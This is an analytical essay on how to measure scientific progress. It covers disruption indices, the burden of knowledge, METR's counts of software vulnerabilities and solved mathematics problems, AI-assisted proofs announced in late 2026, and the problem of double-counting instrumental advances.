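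In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) compared countries by the share of their papers with a positive disruption score. Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest, at 57.5 and 56 per cent, while China had 26.9 per cent. The ten highest-scoring countries published an average of 1,836 papers each, compared with 27,196 for the ten lowest. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may partly reflect the citation habits of small research systems, or authors replacing international references with local ones. This is strong evidence against using the index to rank countries. It also weakens comparisons over time, because citation habits in 1950 differed from today's.

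The main argument that disruptiveness has declined is that many studies agree. Wu and colleagues, who include Park, Leahey and Funk, list 105 studies of trends in disruptiveness, and the large majority report a decline. Many of these studies use the same index and overlapping databases, so they may share the same biases. The more useful ones don't rely on citations. One used the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen by 2010 to about a quarter of its peak. Others found that disruptiveness had declined in car models, mobile phones, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints.

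Some of these results may reflect age more than inventiveness. A company's first phone has no predecessors to resemble, so later models will tend to look less disruptive even if its engineers are just as inventive. The exceptions fit this pattern, since Wu and colleagues list rising disruptiveness in young or fast-changing areas such as fetal surgery and AI research. A decline within each maturing field is compatible with a steady rate for science as a whole, as long as new fields keep opening.

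### Crowded fields and the burden of knowledge

If the decline is partly real, one explanation is that new ideas are hard to notice in large fields. Johan Chu and James Evans argued in 2021 that when a field publishes too many papers for anyone to follow, researchers fall back on citing works everyone already knows. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) gives the example of Marion Bradford's 1976 paper on measuring protein, which was still among the most cited in molecular biology nearly fifty years later. If so, hiring more researchers could slow a field down, because their additional papers would make each new idea harder to find.

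Lasting citations can also mean that a problem has stayed solved. Biologists still use Bradford's method because it works. Showing that crowding slows progress would require evidence that researchers overlooked better ideas, which citation counts alone cannot provide.

The economist Benjamin Jones proposed a different explanation in 2009, the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, people have to learn more before they can add to it. They therefore specialize more narrowly, start original work later and rely on larger teams. Jones found that inventors' age at first invention and the size of their teams had both risen.

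Both changes reduce output per person even if researchers are as able as ever. Someone who retires at 65 has 40 inventive years if their first invention comes at 25, but only 35 if it comes at 30. If a project that once needed two people now needs four, a field must double its workforce to complete the same number of projects. The next problem may take longer to reach even if it is no harder in itself, so this explanation differs from the idea that people solve the easy problems first.

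The growth in team size was the largest of the long-term changes in science that Park and colleagues compared, larger than the decline in disruptiveness. But teams may also grow because equipment is expensive or because email makes collaboration easier, and people may start inventing later because employers demand more degrees. It is also unclear whether large teams do less original work. Sobkowicz cites an analysis of 65 million papers, patents and software products that found small teams more disruptive, but Petersen and colleagues found the relationship very weak, and reversed for teams of eight or more.

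### Measures that disagree

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) compare five measures of research productivity and find that they do not all move together, so the choice of measure matters. Publications per researcher have risen sharply, AI-assisted papers have gained a larger share of citations, and people write and program faster with AI in experiments. But novelty and disruption show no similar gains, and the number of breakthroughs has not kept pace with the number of papers.

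A paper can score high on novelty but low on disruption, even though Castellacci and colleagues group the two together. Li and colleagues analysed 41 million papers and found that those combining ideas in unusual ways tended to be less disruptive. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers laid the foundation for modern computing, but it would score as conventional on a measure based on unusual combinations of references, because its seven references were all standard works for a young logician.

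Much of the disagreement comes from mixing averages with totals. In *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, Cowen and Southwood (2019) surveyed a wide range of measures and found that many per-person measures suggested a slowdown, while measures of total progress were mostly doing well. They concluded that whether progress is slowing depends on how much weight each kind of measure deserves. The total is the relevant figure for how fast humanity solves problems, and a falling average score per paper is weak evidence of a change in that total.

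Papers and patents show that research activity has grown enormously and that breakthroughs have not increased at the same rate. They do not show whether the yearly number of breakthroughs has risen or fallen. The closest available answer is that the number of highly disruptive works has stayed nearly constant, but this finding depends on the disputed index. Correcting the faulty records could shift the trend in either direction, because the share of faulty records fell while the total number of papers grew.

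### Papers written with AI

AI has made publication counts even harder to interpret. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study of 2.1 million preprints in which researchers who adopted language models produced between 23.7 and 89.3 per cent more papers, depending on their field and background. The gains were largest in the social sciences and humanities and among non-native English speakers. Some of the increase is a real benefit, because difficulty writing in English no longer delays the publication of good results. But the study also found many papers with more complex language and weaker content.

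Another study they cite covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and includes uses of AI well beyond writing. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Scientists who adopted AI may already have been more productive, so AI probably did not cause the whole difference. The study also linked AI adoption to a 4.63 per cent fall in the range of topics scientists studied.

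Some of the additional papers are worthless. An audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers found a fabricated reference in one in 277 papers in early 2026, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) describes how Spick and colleagues studied papers based on 36 public health datasets. They forecast the number of papers from pre-2023 trends and compared it with the actual number to detect a surge in formulaic, possibly AI-assisted work.

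Even a modest effect on writing speed could look like a scientific boom. If half of all researchers began publishing 50 per cent more papers, and both halves had been equally productive before, world output would rise by 25 per cent. That is about four years of growth at 5.5 per cent, and it could happen without any additional discoveries. The 5.5 per cent rate covers only the years to 2021, before language models came into wide use, so it can serve as a baseline for detecting a surge in publications. Showing that discovery has also accelerated requires evidence of what the additional papers contain.

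## Counting solved problems and broken records

Identifying what a new paper contributes usually requires an expert. Researchers can avoid some of that work by deciding in advance what will count as progress. They choose a list of open problems, or a score such as a program's speed on a fixed task. Then they note the date of each solution or new record and check whether the running total starts to grow faster.

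### Grace's study of algorithms

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace used scores this way to see how quickly algorithms improve. Chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and perhaps half of that came from faster hardware. Some programs for mixed integer programming, a way of finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, had roughly doubled in speed every year.

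Grace warned that integer programming had attracted attention because it was improving so fast. Her data on Boolean satisfiability, the task of finding values that make a logical formula true, show how much such selection matters. Programs for this task improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year in organized competitions, but significantly faster in surveys where the test problems were chosen afterwards.

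The choice of scale, like the choice between absolute and proportional rates, can decide whether progress seems to speed up. In Grace's example, each time a chess program's speed doubles, it can examine twice as many positions, but its rating rises by only a roughly fixed amount. A sharp bend at one date is better evidence that progress sped up than gradual steepening is, because switching between smooth scales reshapes the whole curve and can't create a sharp bend.

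### METR's count of vulnerabilities

In METR's August 2026 note on discovery, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for a bend in the trend of discoveries around January 2026, when they thought the effects of AI might become visible. They counted all public discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI. They had AI agents collect the data, audited the results and warned that mistakes probably remained.

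The sharpest rise was in software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit. The table shows four of the series. The yearly rates are calculated as if discoveries continued at the same pace for the rest of 2026.

| Software | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026 | Counted up to | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Linked to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 | 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
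| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 | 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

Discoveries credited to AI account for much of the rise at OpenSSL but almost none of it at Microsoft. Another nine OpenSSL discoveries had a plausible but unconfirmed link to AI. METR could not tell whether many people used AI without mentioning it or companies also spent more on ordinary searches because they feared that attackers would use AI.

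The rise is smaller for the vulnerabilities that matter most. In the first half of 2026, the security firm VulnCheck recorded 45 per cent more vulnerabilities than in the previous six months, but only 10 per cent more that attackers were known to have exploited. Attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the second figure may still rise. METR also found that severe vulnerabilities generally increased less than minor ones. cURL was an exception, with vulnerabilities above the lowest severity grade rising from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026.

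These figures show a real acceleration in finding flaws, but they do not measure how secure software is. A program with many newly discovered flaws may be safer than before if its developers fix them promptly.

### METR's count of mathematics

METR found that progress in mathematics has probably accelerated too, though this is less certain. Mathematicians posted 377 combinatorics preprints in January 2026 and 743 in July. Preprint counts have the same weaknesses as other publication counts, so METR also used five lists of open problems.

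- Hilbert's 23 problems of 1900 make 28 entries in METR's count. Twelve have dated solutions, the last from 1998.
- Stephen Smale's list of 1998 has 18 problems, five of them solved by August 2026.
- The Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize list of 2000 has seven problems. Only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had a solution by early August 2026.
- The Open Problems Project has 78 problems in computational geometry. Researchers had solved 13 by 2010 and only four since.
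- Ben Green's list, which the mathematician has circulated since 2018, has 100 problems in number theory, combinatorics and related fields. METR scored it as 101 entries, of which 13 had solutions dated between 2019 and 2025.

By METR's count, AI had helped settle two of these problems and half of another in 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's Claude Fable model disproved the Jacobian conjecture from Smale's list, which concerns when polynomial formulas can be reversed. Liam Price and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro settled Green's Problem 44, and OpenAI's Astra model settled half of his Problem 100. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration.

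A much longer list comes from Paul Erdős, who posed thousands of questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a database of them. METR dated each solution by the paper Bloom cites for it, and found that the rate of solutions rose in 2024 and rose further in 2026, when AI solved many of the problems. But Bloom warns against using his records to measure how quickly mathematicians solve problems, because a solution may reach him decades late. METR also had no good explanation for the rise in 2024, which makes it harder to attribute a later rise to AI.

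### Algorithms and METR's explanations

METR found no clear acceleration in any of its seven series on algorithms. The chess program Stockfish gained about 675 rating points between 2013 and 2026, and its developers credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6 per cent faster. Stockfish's average gain of about 50 points a year came from software alone, while Grace's figure of 50 points included gains from faster hardware. This may mean chess software improves faster than it used to, but the comparison is loose because Grace looked at the best programs of each period and METR followed only one.

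Progress in integer programming slowed. Gurobi, a commercial solver, became 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 per cent faster in its releases from 2022 to 2025, a total gain of about 40 per cent in four releases. Grace had reported yearly doubling for some programs. AI contributed to two other series, though neither contribution was large by the standards of its series. It made five improvements in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and it cut the record time for training an image classifier by about 23 per cent.

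METR suggested several reasons why the discovery of vulnerabilities had accelerated while the discovery of better algorithms had not. People may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would donate up to $100 million worth of access to one of its models for finding and fixing them. Language models may suit some tasks better than others, perhaps because developers trained them more heavily on those tasks. Companies may be keeping better algorithms secret. Poor records may hide an acceleration, since errors in dating discoveries make a change in pace look more gradual.

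METR found the algorithm results puzzling. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported new records on all five optimization problems they attempted, using a simple model and very little computing power. If records were that easy to break, METR would have expected people to break many more of them.

### A test on Green's list

Green's list is large enough for a simple test of whether chance could explain the early 2026 results. Mathematicians solved 13 of its entries from 2019 to 2025, or 1.86 a year. In the first seven or eight months of 2026 there were three more results, if half of Problem 100 counts as one. The third was Ma, Tang and Xu's solution of Problem 90.

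If solutions arrive independently and at a constant average rate, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k solutions is:

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

Here λ is the expected number. For seven and a half months, λ is 1.86 × 7.5 ÷ 12, or 1.16.

| Solutions in seven and a half months | Probability at the old rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3% |
| 1 | 36.4% |
| 2 | 21.1% |
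| 3 or more | 11.2% |

The probability of three or more solutions by chance is therefore 10 per cent for seven months and 13 per cent for eight. It rises to about 14 per cent after allowing for uncertainty in the old rate, which is based on only 13 solutions. If solving half a problem does not count, there were only two solutions, and the probability of at least two is 32 per cent.

The test would probably have missed a moderate acceleration. To be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, the result had to include at least four solutions from Green's list in that period. Even if the true rate had doubled, that would have happened only about one time in five. The list therefore gave little evidence either way in August, and METR was right to be cautious.

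### From September to December 2026

METR's data end in August. AI helped solve many more famous problems in the following months. The table shows whether six of the main results concern problems on Hilbert's, Smale's or the Clay list.

| Made public | Result | On which of the three lists |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | The Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down | Smale, Clay |
| 6 October | Unique Games Conjecture | None |
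| 6 October | L = BPL | None |
| 26 October | Local smoothing conjecture | None |
| 26 October | Yang–Mills theory exists mathematically | Clay (half of the problem) |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Hilbert, Smale, Clay |

OpenAI's model showed that the Navier–Stokes equations sometimes make a fluid's speed infinite, which Scientific American notes is impossible in nature. It also proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically well defined. This is half of a Clay problem, and the other half, known as the mass gap, remains open. The physicists reviewing the Yang–Mills proof later released its computer-checked code with an assessment, according to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*.

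Two results in the table date from 6 October. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is intractable in general to find approximations even slightly better than those the standard methods give. L = BPL means that random choices add no power to computations that use very little memory. Both results belong to a much larger batch, which OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science alone.

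The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge and Claude proved it in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

In August 2026, METR considered the Clay list too sparse to be useful. Mathematicians had solved one of its seven problems in 26 years. AI then helped solve two more, and half of another, in less than four months. If the three full solutions had been equally likely to come at any time since 2000, the chance of two or more coming after mid-August would have been about 1 in 2,500. A sparse list can reveal a change this large, even though it is unlikely to reveal a doubling in the rate of solutions.

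This calculation assumes that the results are independent. Two results from the same laboratory would not be, because one new model can solve many problems. But the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results came from different companies, and OpenAI's October batch included solutions in many other fields. We can therefore be confident that people and AI together solved prominent mathematical problems much faster in late 2026 than in earlier years.

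Three of the six results in the table do not appear on any of the three lists. Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, after the three lists were finished. A fixed list prevents researchers from picking problems after seeing the solutions, but it also leaves out questions that become important later. Researchers can add newer questions by starting a new list every few years and reporting each list separately.

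### One proof on several lists

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts on Hilbert's, Smale's and Clay's lists, and the Navier–Stokes proof counts on Smale's and Clay's. With half a point for Yang–Mills, the results in the table add one solution to Hilbert's list, two to Smale's and two and a half to Clay's. Because the lists overlap, two and a half solved problems count as five and a half solutions. The totals may rise further, because the October batch could include other problems on the lists.

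Separate charts of the lists would show three bends in the same autumn, which might look like three independent signs of acceleration. Researchers can avoid this by merging the lists and removing duplicates before counting. They could still give more weight to a problem that several experts had chosen, since that suggests it is important, but solving the Riemann hypothesis would count as one event in any probability calculation.

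Even a single list can have this difficulty. Hilbert's original list of 23 problems puts the Riemann hypothesis and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, under one number. Someone counting solved problems on the list would still have to mark that one as unfinished.

A proof can also settle several problems at once if one of them implies the others. The local smoothing conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus. IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026) explains that it implies two other well-known conjectures, Kakeya's and Stein's, so its proof can be counted as one solution or three. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, so counting manuscripts instead of groups almost doubles the total.

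Some solutions create new problems. In October, OpenAI also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-held assumption about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic puzzles. Hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to argue that other tasks have no fast algorithms, so researchers now have to reconsider how fast those tasks could be.

### Records that reach their limit

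One of the series that METR called flat in August fell sharply in October. The number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers grows roughly as n^ω. The best proven upper limit on the exponent ω fell from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.38 in 1990, but the six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total. OpenAI's October release lowered it from about 2.37 to 2.25, about 50 times as much as those six improvements combined.

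This result helps to assess METR's explanations. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model that produced the October batch used the equivalent of about three hours of intensive computation per solution, so a large amount of computation per problem was not the main reason for those solutions. The whole batch still took a lot of computation, and the model was newer than those available to the public. The flat line in August probably reflected what earlier models could do, or what people had asked them to attempt, more than a permanent feature of the problem.

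The series may have ended on 24 November, when OpenAI published a preprint arguing that no exact algorithm can have an exponent below 2.25. The computer-checked version covers only methods that do not use division, and nobody had announced an independent review when the preprint appeared, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports a competing claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the best possible exponent is 2. If OpenAI's argument holds, nobody can improve the exponent any further, and a chart of future records would show no progress because the problem is solved.

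A record related to the Riemann hypothesis has already reached its limit. The hypothesis is that certain points, the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line. In August an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove it but raised the share of these points known to lie on that line, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). The November proof raised that share to 100 per cent. Researchers who use records to measure a rate should therefore drop a series once it reaches its limit and add others chosen by a rule set beforehand.

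The size of an improvement can also be a poor guide to its importance. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In October, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman used an idea from an Anthropic model to lower the exponent in the problem's running time from 2 to 1.9992. The change would be invisible on a chart, but Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, notes that it disproved a conjecture about half a century old. He also expects no immediate practical use for this or the other October results. Whether a solution that nobody uses should count depends on why people wanted it.

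### When a problem is solved, and who solved it

Solutions can be hard to date. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute considers awarding a prize only after a solution has been published, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. Counting prizes would therefore date the Riemann proof to late 2028 at the earliest. Dating solutions by their first computer-checked proof is quicker, but it doesn't work for most older results because nobody checked them by computer when they appeared.

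A computer check confirms that a formal statement follows from accepted assumptions, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the original problem. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code for the Navier–Stokes proof did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its model may have found two different proofs. One valid proof is enough to count a problem as solved.

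About 42 per cent of the main results in the October release had computer-checked proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A cautious count could include only the computer-checked results at first and add the rest as people check them. That count would still have risen by well over a hundred in one day.

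An apparently new solution may also be an old one. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The model had actually found existing papers that Bloom did not know about, as SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts. Finding these papers was useful, but anyone measuring the rate of discovery has to count each solution in the year its authors wrote it.

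Credit for new results is often disputed or shared. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge were working on closely related questions about fluids before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, and Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI had learned of their approach. OpenAI denied the allegations. The company says it started work on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). For the Riemann proof, Alpöge chose which approaches to explore, but he says Claude far surpassed him in the final stages.

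These disputes affect how much of the increase in solved problems we should attribute to AI, but not the total number solved. The attribution also depends on what mathematicians would have solved without AI. If Buckmaster and Alpöge were close to a solution, OpenAI may have brought it forward by only a short time. That would be a much smaller contribution than solving a problem that would otherwise have stayed open for another fifty years.

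### Unpublished failures and discoveries

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372, or about 9 per cent. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that the company has not published which problems the model failed to solve. With the full list, outsiders could give the same problems to later models and measure the change. They could also check whether the solved problems were easier or less important than the others. Willison (2026) similarly complained that OpenAI did not report how many attempts had failed when it released ten results in August.

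The best available substitute is an independent ranking. The October release solved 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that Proof of Atlas ranked as most important. That is 18 per cent, twice the share it solved of all the problems OpenAI tried, so the model was clearly not just solving obscure questions. The figure depends on the ranking, and it would be more convincing if the list had been fixed before the release.

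Companies also decide when to publish, which distorts the timing. A monthly chart would show hundreds of solutions in October because they were published on 6 October, although the model found them over several weeks. METR suspects that companies keep some algorithmic improvements secret for commercial reasons. If so, public records understate the current rate, and a later release could make an earlier acceleration look recent.

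Part of the autumn surge may also come from a backlog. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that after OpenAI announced its ten August results, users found that other models could solve some of the same problems. Nobody had asked them before, or at least not in the right way. When people first apply a new method to a large collection of old problems, the number solved rises quickly, then more slowly once they have tried the easier ones. The pace will stay high only if models keep improving or people keep posing new questions that the models can answer.

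### Problems that are easy to check

Every series in METR's note depends on results that are fairly easy to check, such as a proof, a faster program or a flaw in software. AI developers can also use such checks to train their models, so progress may be unusually fast in the areas where it is easiest to count. Grace had already warned that easily measured abilities may improve faster than the ones people care about. METR had no series for discoveries in physics, chemistry or biology, and notes that researchers in those fields mostly judge one another's work qualitatively.

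Twenty-eight winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, raised the same concern in an open letter after the Navier–Stokes announcement. They warned that using open problems to test AI could close off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 mathematicians have signed the letter. Alpöge does not yet understand every argument in his own Riemann proof. The problem is solved by Laudan's standard, but Dellsén holds that progress requires scientists to grasp an explanation, so much of the progress may still lie ahead.

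A proof that nobody understands can still be useful, because mathematicians can rely on its conclusion. Many had already proved results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those results now hold without that assumption. Aaronson expects people to draw new ideas from the October papers once they understand them. How quickly they do so would be a useful second measure, and new ideas could come much more slowly than solutions.

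## Problems that matter only as a means

People want some problems solved for their own sake and others only because the solution helps with something else. A disease that kills children is a final problem. Growing the disease's parasite in a laboratory is an instrumental problem, because it matters only as a step towards a treatment. Someone has to decide which problems count as final, since even a cure is strictly a means to a longer and healthier life.

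A problem can matter both for its own sake and as a means to solving others. Mathematicians have wanted to settle the Riemann hypothesis for its own sake, but hundreds or thousands of papers also assume it, as the mathematician Ken Ono points out in HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*. People can also differ on whether a problem matters for its own sake. According to Hindustan Times, mathematicians care whether Yang–Mills theory is well defined, while many physicists find the question of little relevance because the theory already matches their data.

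A problem can also lose its purpose. Engineers who found a faster way to rewind video cassettes solved a real problem, but it stopped mattering when people stopped using cassettes. The same happens in pure mathematics. William Thurston proved an important conjecture about the shapes of three-dimensional spaces, but only for one large class of them. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston (1993) expected the proof's logical value to be temporary, because a general proof would make it obsolete. Grigori Perelman supplied the general proof in 2002 and 2003.

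### What constitutes progress and what promotes it

Philosophers of science similarly distinguish events that are progress from events that only lead to it. The distinction came up in a dispute about N-rays, a form of radiation that the physicist René Blondlot reported in 1903 but that does not exist. Alexander Bird, who equates progress with the growth of knowledge, held that even if Blondlot's belief had happened to be true, it would not have been progress, because Blondlot had no good evidence for it.

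Darrell Rowbottom replied that evidence might be only a means to progress, not part of it (*N-rays and the semantic view of scientific progress*, 2008). Bird agreed that philosophers must separate what constitutes progress from what promotes it, and used the distinction to answer another of Rowbottom's objections. In *What scientific progress is not* (2010), Rowbottom added that even false beliefs may promote progress.

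Neither of them explained what promoting progress involves. Dellsén, in *Promoting Scientific Progress*, proposes that an event promotes progress to the extent that it raises the expected amount of future progress. Let ρ(Dᵢ) be the amount of progress in a possible future Dᵢ, and Ch the chance of that future. An event E promotes progress if:

Σ ρ(Dᵢ) × Ch(Dᵢ would follow if E occurred) > Σ ρ(Dᵢ) × Ch(Dᵢ)

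Suppose a laboratory with a new microscope has an even chance of making ten discoveries or two, so it can expect six. Without the microscope, it has a 20 per cent chance of making ten and an 80 per cent chance of making two, so it can expect 3.6. The microscope promotes progress by 2.4 discoveries, even if the laboratory ends up making only two.

Whether an event promotes progress depends on what would have happened without it. A botched experiment does not promote progress if the scientists would have discovered more by getting it right the first time, even if they learn from the mistake and make a discovery later. Dellsén compares promoting progress to instrumental value and constituting progress to intrinsic value, and notes that one event can do both. For example, a new experimental result is knowledge in itself and may also support a theory that leads to more knowledge.

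Bakshi, in *on scientific progress*, rejects the distinction because it seems to demote most of what scientists do. About 80 of the 100 most cited scientific papers are about methods or techniques. Bakshi's best example is the magnets in the Large Hadron Collider. The energy of each proton beam, in tera-electronvolts, is roughly 0.3 times the magnets' field strength in tesla times their bending radius in kilometres, so a field of 8.3 tesla and a radius of 2.8 kilometres give about 7 tera-electronvolts. Physicists could not have detected the Higgs boson in 2012 without magnets this strong, so Bakshi thinks building them was progress in its own right.

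The example shows that a means can be indispensable. But much of the magnets' value lies in the discoveries they made possible, so the example doesn't justify counting the magnets and the Higgs boson as two separate gains.

### Flour, bread and faster chips

Economists face the same difficulty when they add up a country's output. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells the bread for $5. Sales total $8, but the bread is worth only $5. Gross domestic product (GDP) therefore counts $5, which is also the sum of what each person added: $1, $1 and $3. Total sales also depend on how people divide up the work. If the baker bought the mill, sales would fall to $6 even though the amount of bread stayed the same.

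Suppose a faster chip makes a new simulation possible, and chemists use the simulation to find a drug that nobody would have found otherwise. The drug gives patients 90,000 extra years of healthy life.

| Problem solved | Healthy years, full credit for each | Healthy years, equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chip | 90,000 | 30,000 |
| Simulation | 90,000 | 30,000 |
| Drug | 90,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 270,000 | 90,000 |

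Giving each of the three full credit would count the patients' gain three times, although it seems fair because patients would have gained none of the 90,000 years if any one had been missing. We can use prices to measure how much the miller contributed to the bread, but many ideas have no price, so splitting the credit equally is only a convention.

The right split also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the drug gives patients 6,000 healthy years annually, and chemists would have found it five years later by ordinary laboratory work, the chip and the simulation together contributed 30,000 healthy years. The chip would also get a share of the credit for everything else people do with it.

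GDP does count some tools at full value. It includes a bakery's new oven as investment when the bakery buys it because, unlike flour, the oven lasts for years. To calculate net domestic product, statisticians then subtract the wear on such equipment. We could treat chips similarly by crediting a new chip with its expected contribution when it appears and deducting that amount from the credit for later drugs.

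As with the lemmas in a proof, double counting distorts measured acceleration only if the number of steps per final solution changes. If researchers develop ten drugs a year and each requires two new tools, the count is 30 solved problems a year. If each drug later requires five new tools, the count doubles to 60, but patients still get only ten new drugs a year.

### Chips, patches and arms races

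Chip density matters almost entirely as a means. Transistor counts have risen more than a million-fold, but people's lives haven't improved in proportion. For some uses, such as Grace's chess programs, each doubling adds roughly the same benefit as the last, so exponential progress in chip density produces only linear progress in what people want.

Software patches are harder to value because many fix flaws that nobody would have exploited, and developers cannot know which ones when they write the patches. If each of 1,000 flaws has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 million loss, patching them all prevents an expected loss of $10 million, although about 990 of the patches will have prevented nothing. It therefore makes more sense to value the patching programme as a whole than to judge each patch in hindsight. That value depends on how likely attacks are, which may explain why a surge in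 discovered flaws brings a much smaller gain in security.

In an arms race, each side's solutions can cancel the other's. Suppose one country's engineers solve ten problems a year to make missiles harder to intercept, and a rival's engineers solve ten to intercept them. The count of solved problems rises by twenty a year, yet neither country is safer and both have paid for the research. Better-organised humans would not have these problems. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that developments are neutral for security if they advance offence and defence equally, except that they may give a useful lead to countries he considers responsible. He adds that neutral developments can also have other benefits, such as protection against natural hazards.

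### A proof that nobody understands

Thurston thought that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that they were wrong to treat theorems as the end rather than a means to it. He compared counting theorems to the beginner's mistake of using a computer to print the first 10,000 prime numbers, then realising that the list wasn't what one wanted.

Thurston saw the same desire for understanding in the reaction to the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought the proof was controversial because people still wanted one they could understand, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the result.

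His own career taught him that solving problems can even slow a field down. As a young man he quickly proved several major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to avoid the subject, saying he was solving all its open problems. Many interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard to learn from, and other people saw little credit left to earn.

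When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he sent notes explaining his way of thinking to about 1,200 people and was slow to publish some of his proofs. That field thrived. This is weak evidence of a general pattern, because it is one man's recollection of two subjects that also differed in other ways. But the mathematician David Bessis tells a similar story in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). He announced his best theorem on a conference slide without writing up the proof, and he thinks that claiming the result removed anyone else's incentive to write up a proof.

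The Riemann proof of November 2026 is a much larger test. Levent Alpöge released computer code without a readable paper, and later said that a written version would run to 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). In interviews recorded before the announcement, mathematicians had already considered how they would feel about a computer-checked proof that people could not understand. HeadTopics reports a range of answers:

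- Jordan Ellenberg would not personally regard a computer-checked proof that nobody could read as a proof of the hypothesis.
- Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, would consider it a great achievement, and expected researchers to understand it by studying one part at a time.
- Daniel Litt thought it would matter why people could not follow the proof. Mathematicians could work through one that was merely badly explained. If it was too complex to read in a lifetime, it would mainly increase their confidence in something they already believed.

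De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must be shareable and intelligible and must provide insight, which would disqualify the Riemann proof. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results checked in Lean but calls doing so basically an appeal to authority (Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification*, 2026). Terence Tao said in an October 2026 lecture that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that blindly optimising for it now harms mathematics (The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*).

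Much of this disagreement disappears if we treat whether the hypothesis is true and why it is true as two problems, each with its own solution date. A count could then record the first as solved in 2026 and the second as still open, while accepting the proof as valid.

### More code without more use

Programmers provide the best recent data on how much of an instrumental gain reaches the final product. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, or proposed code changes that it accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

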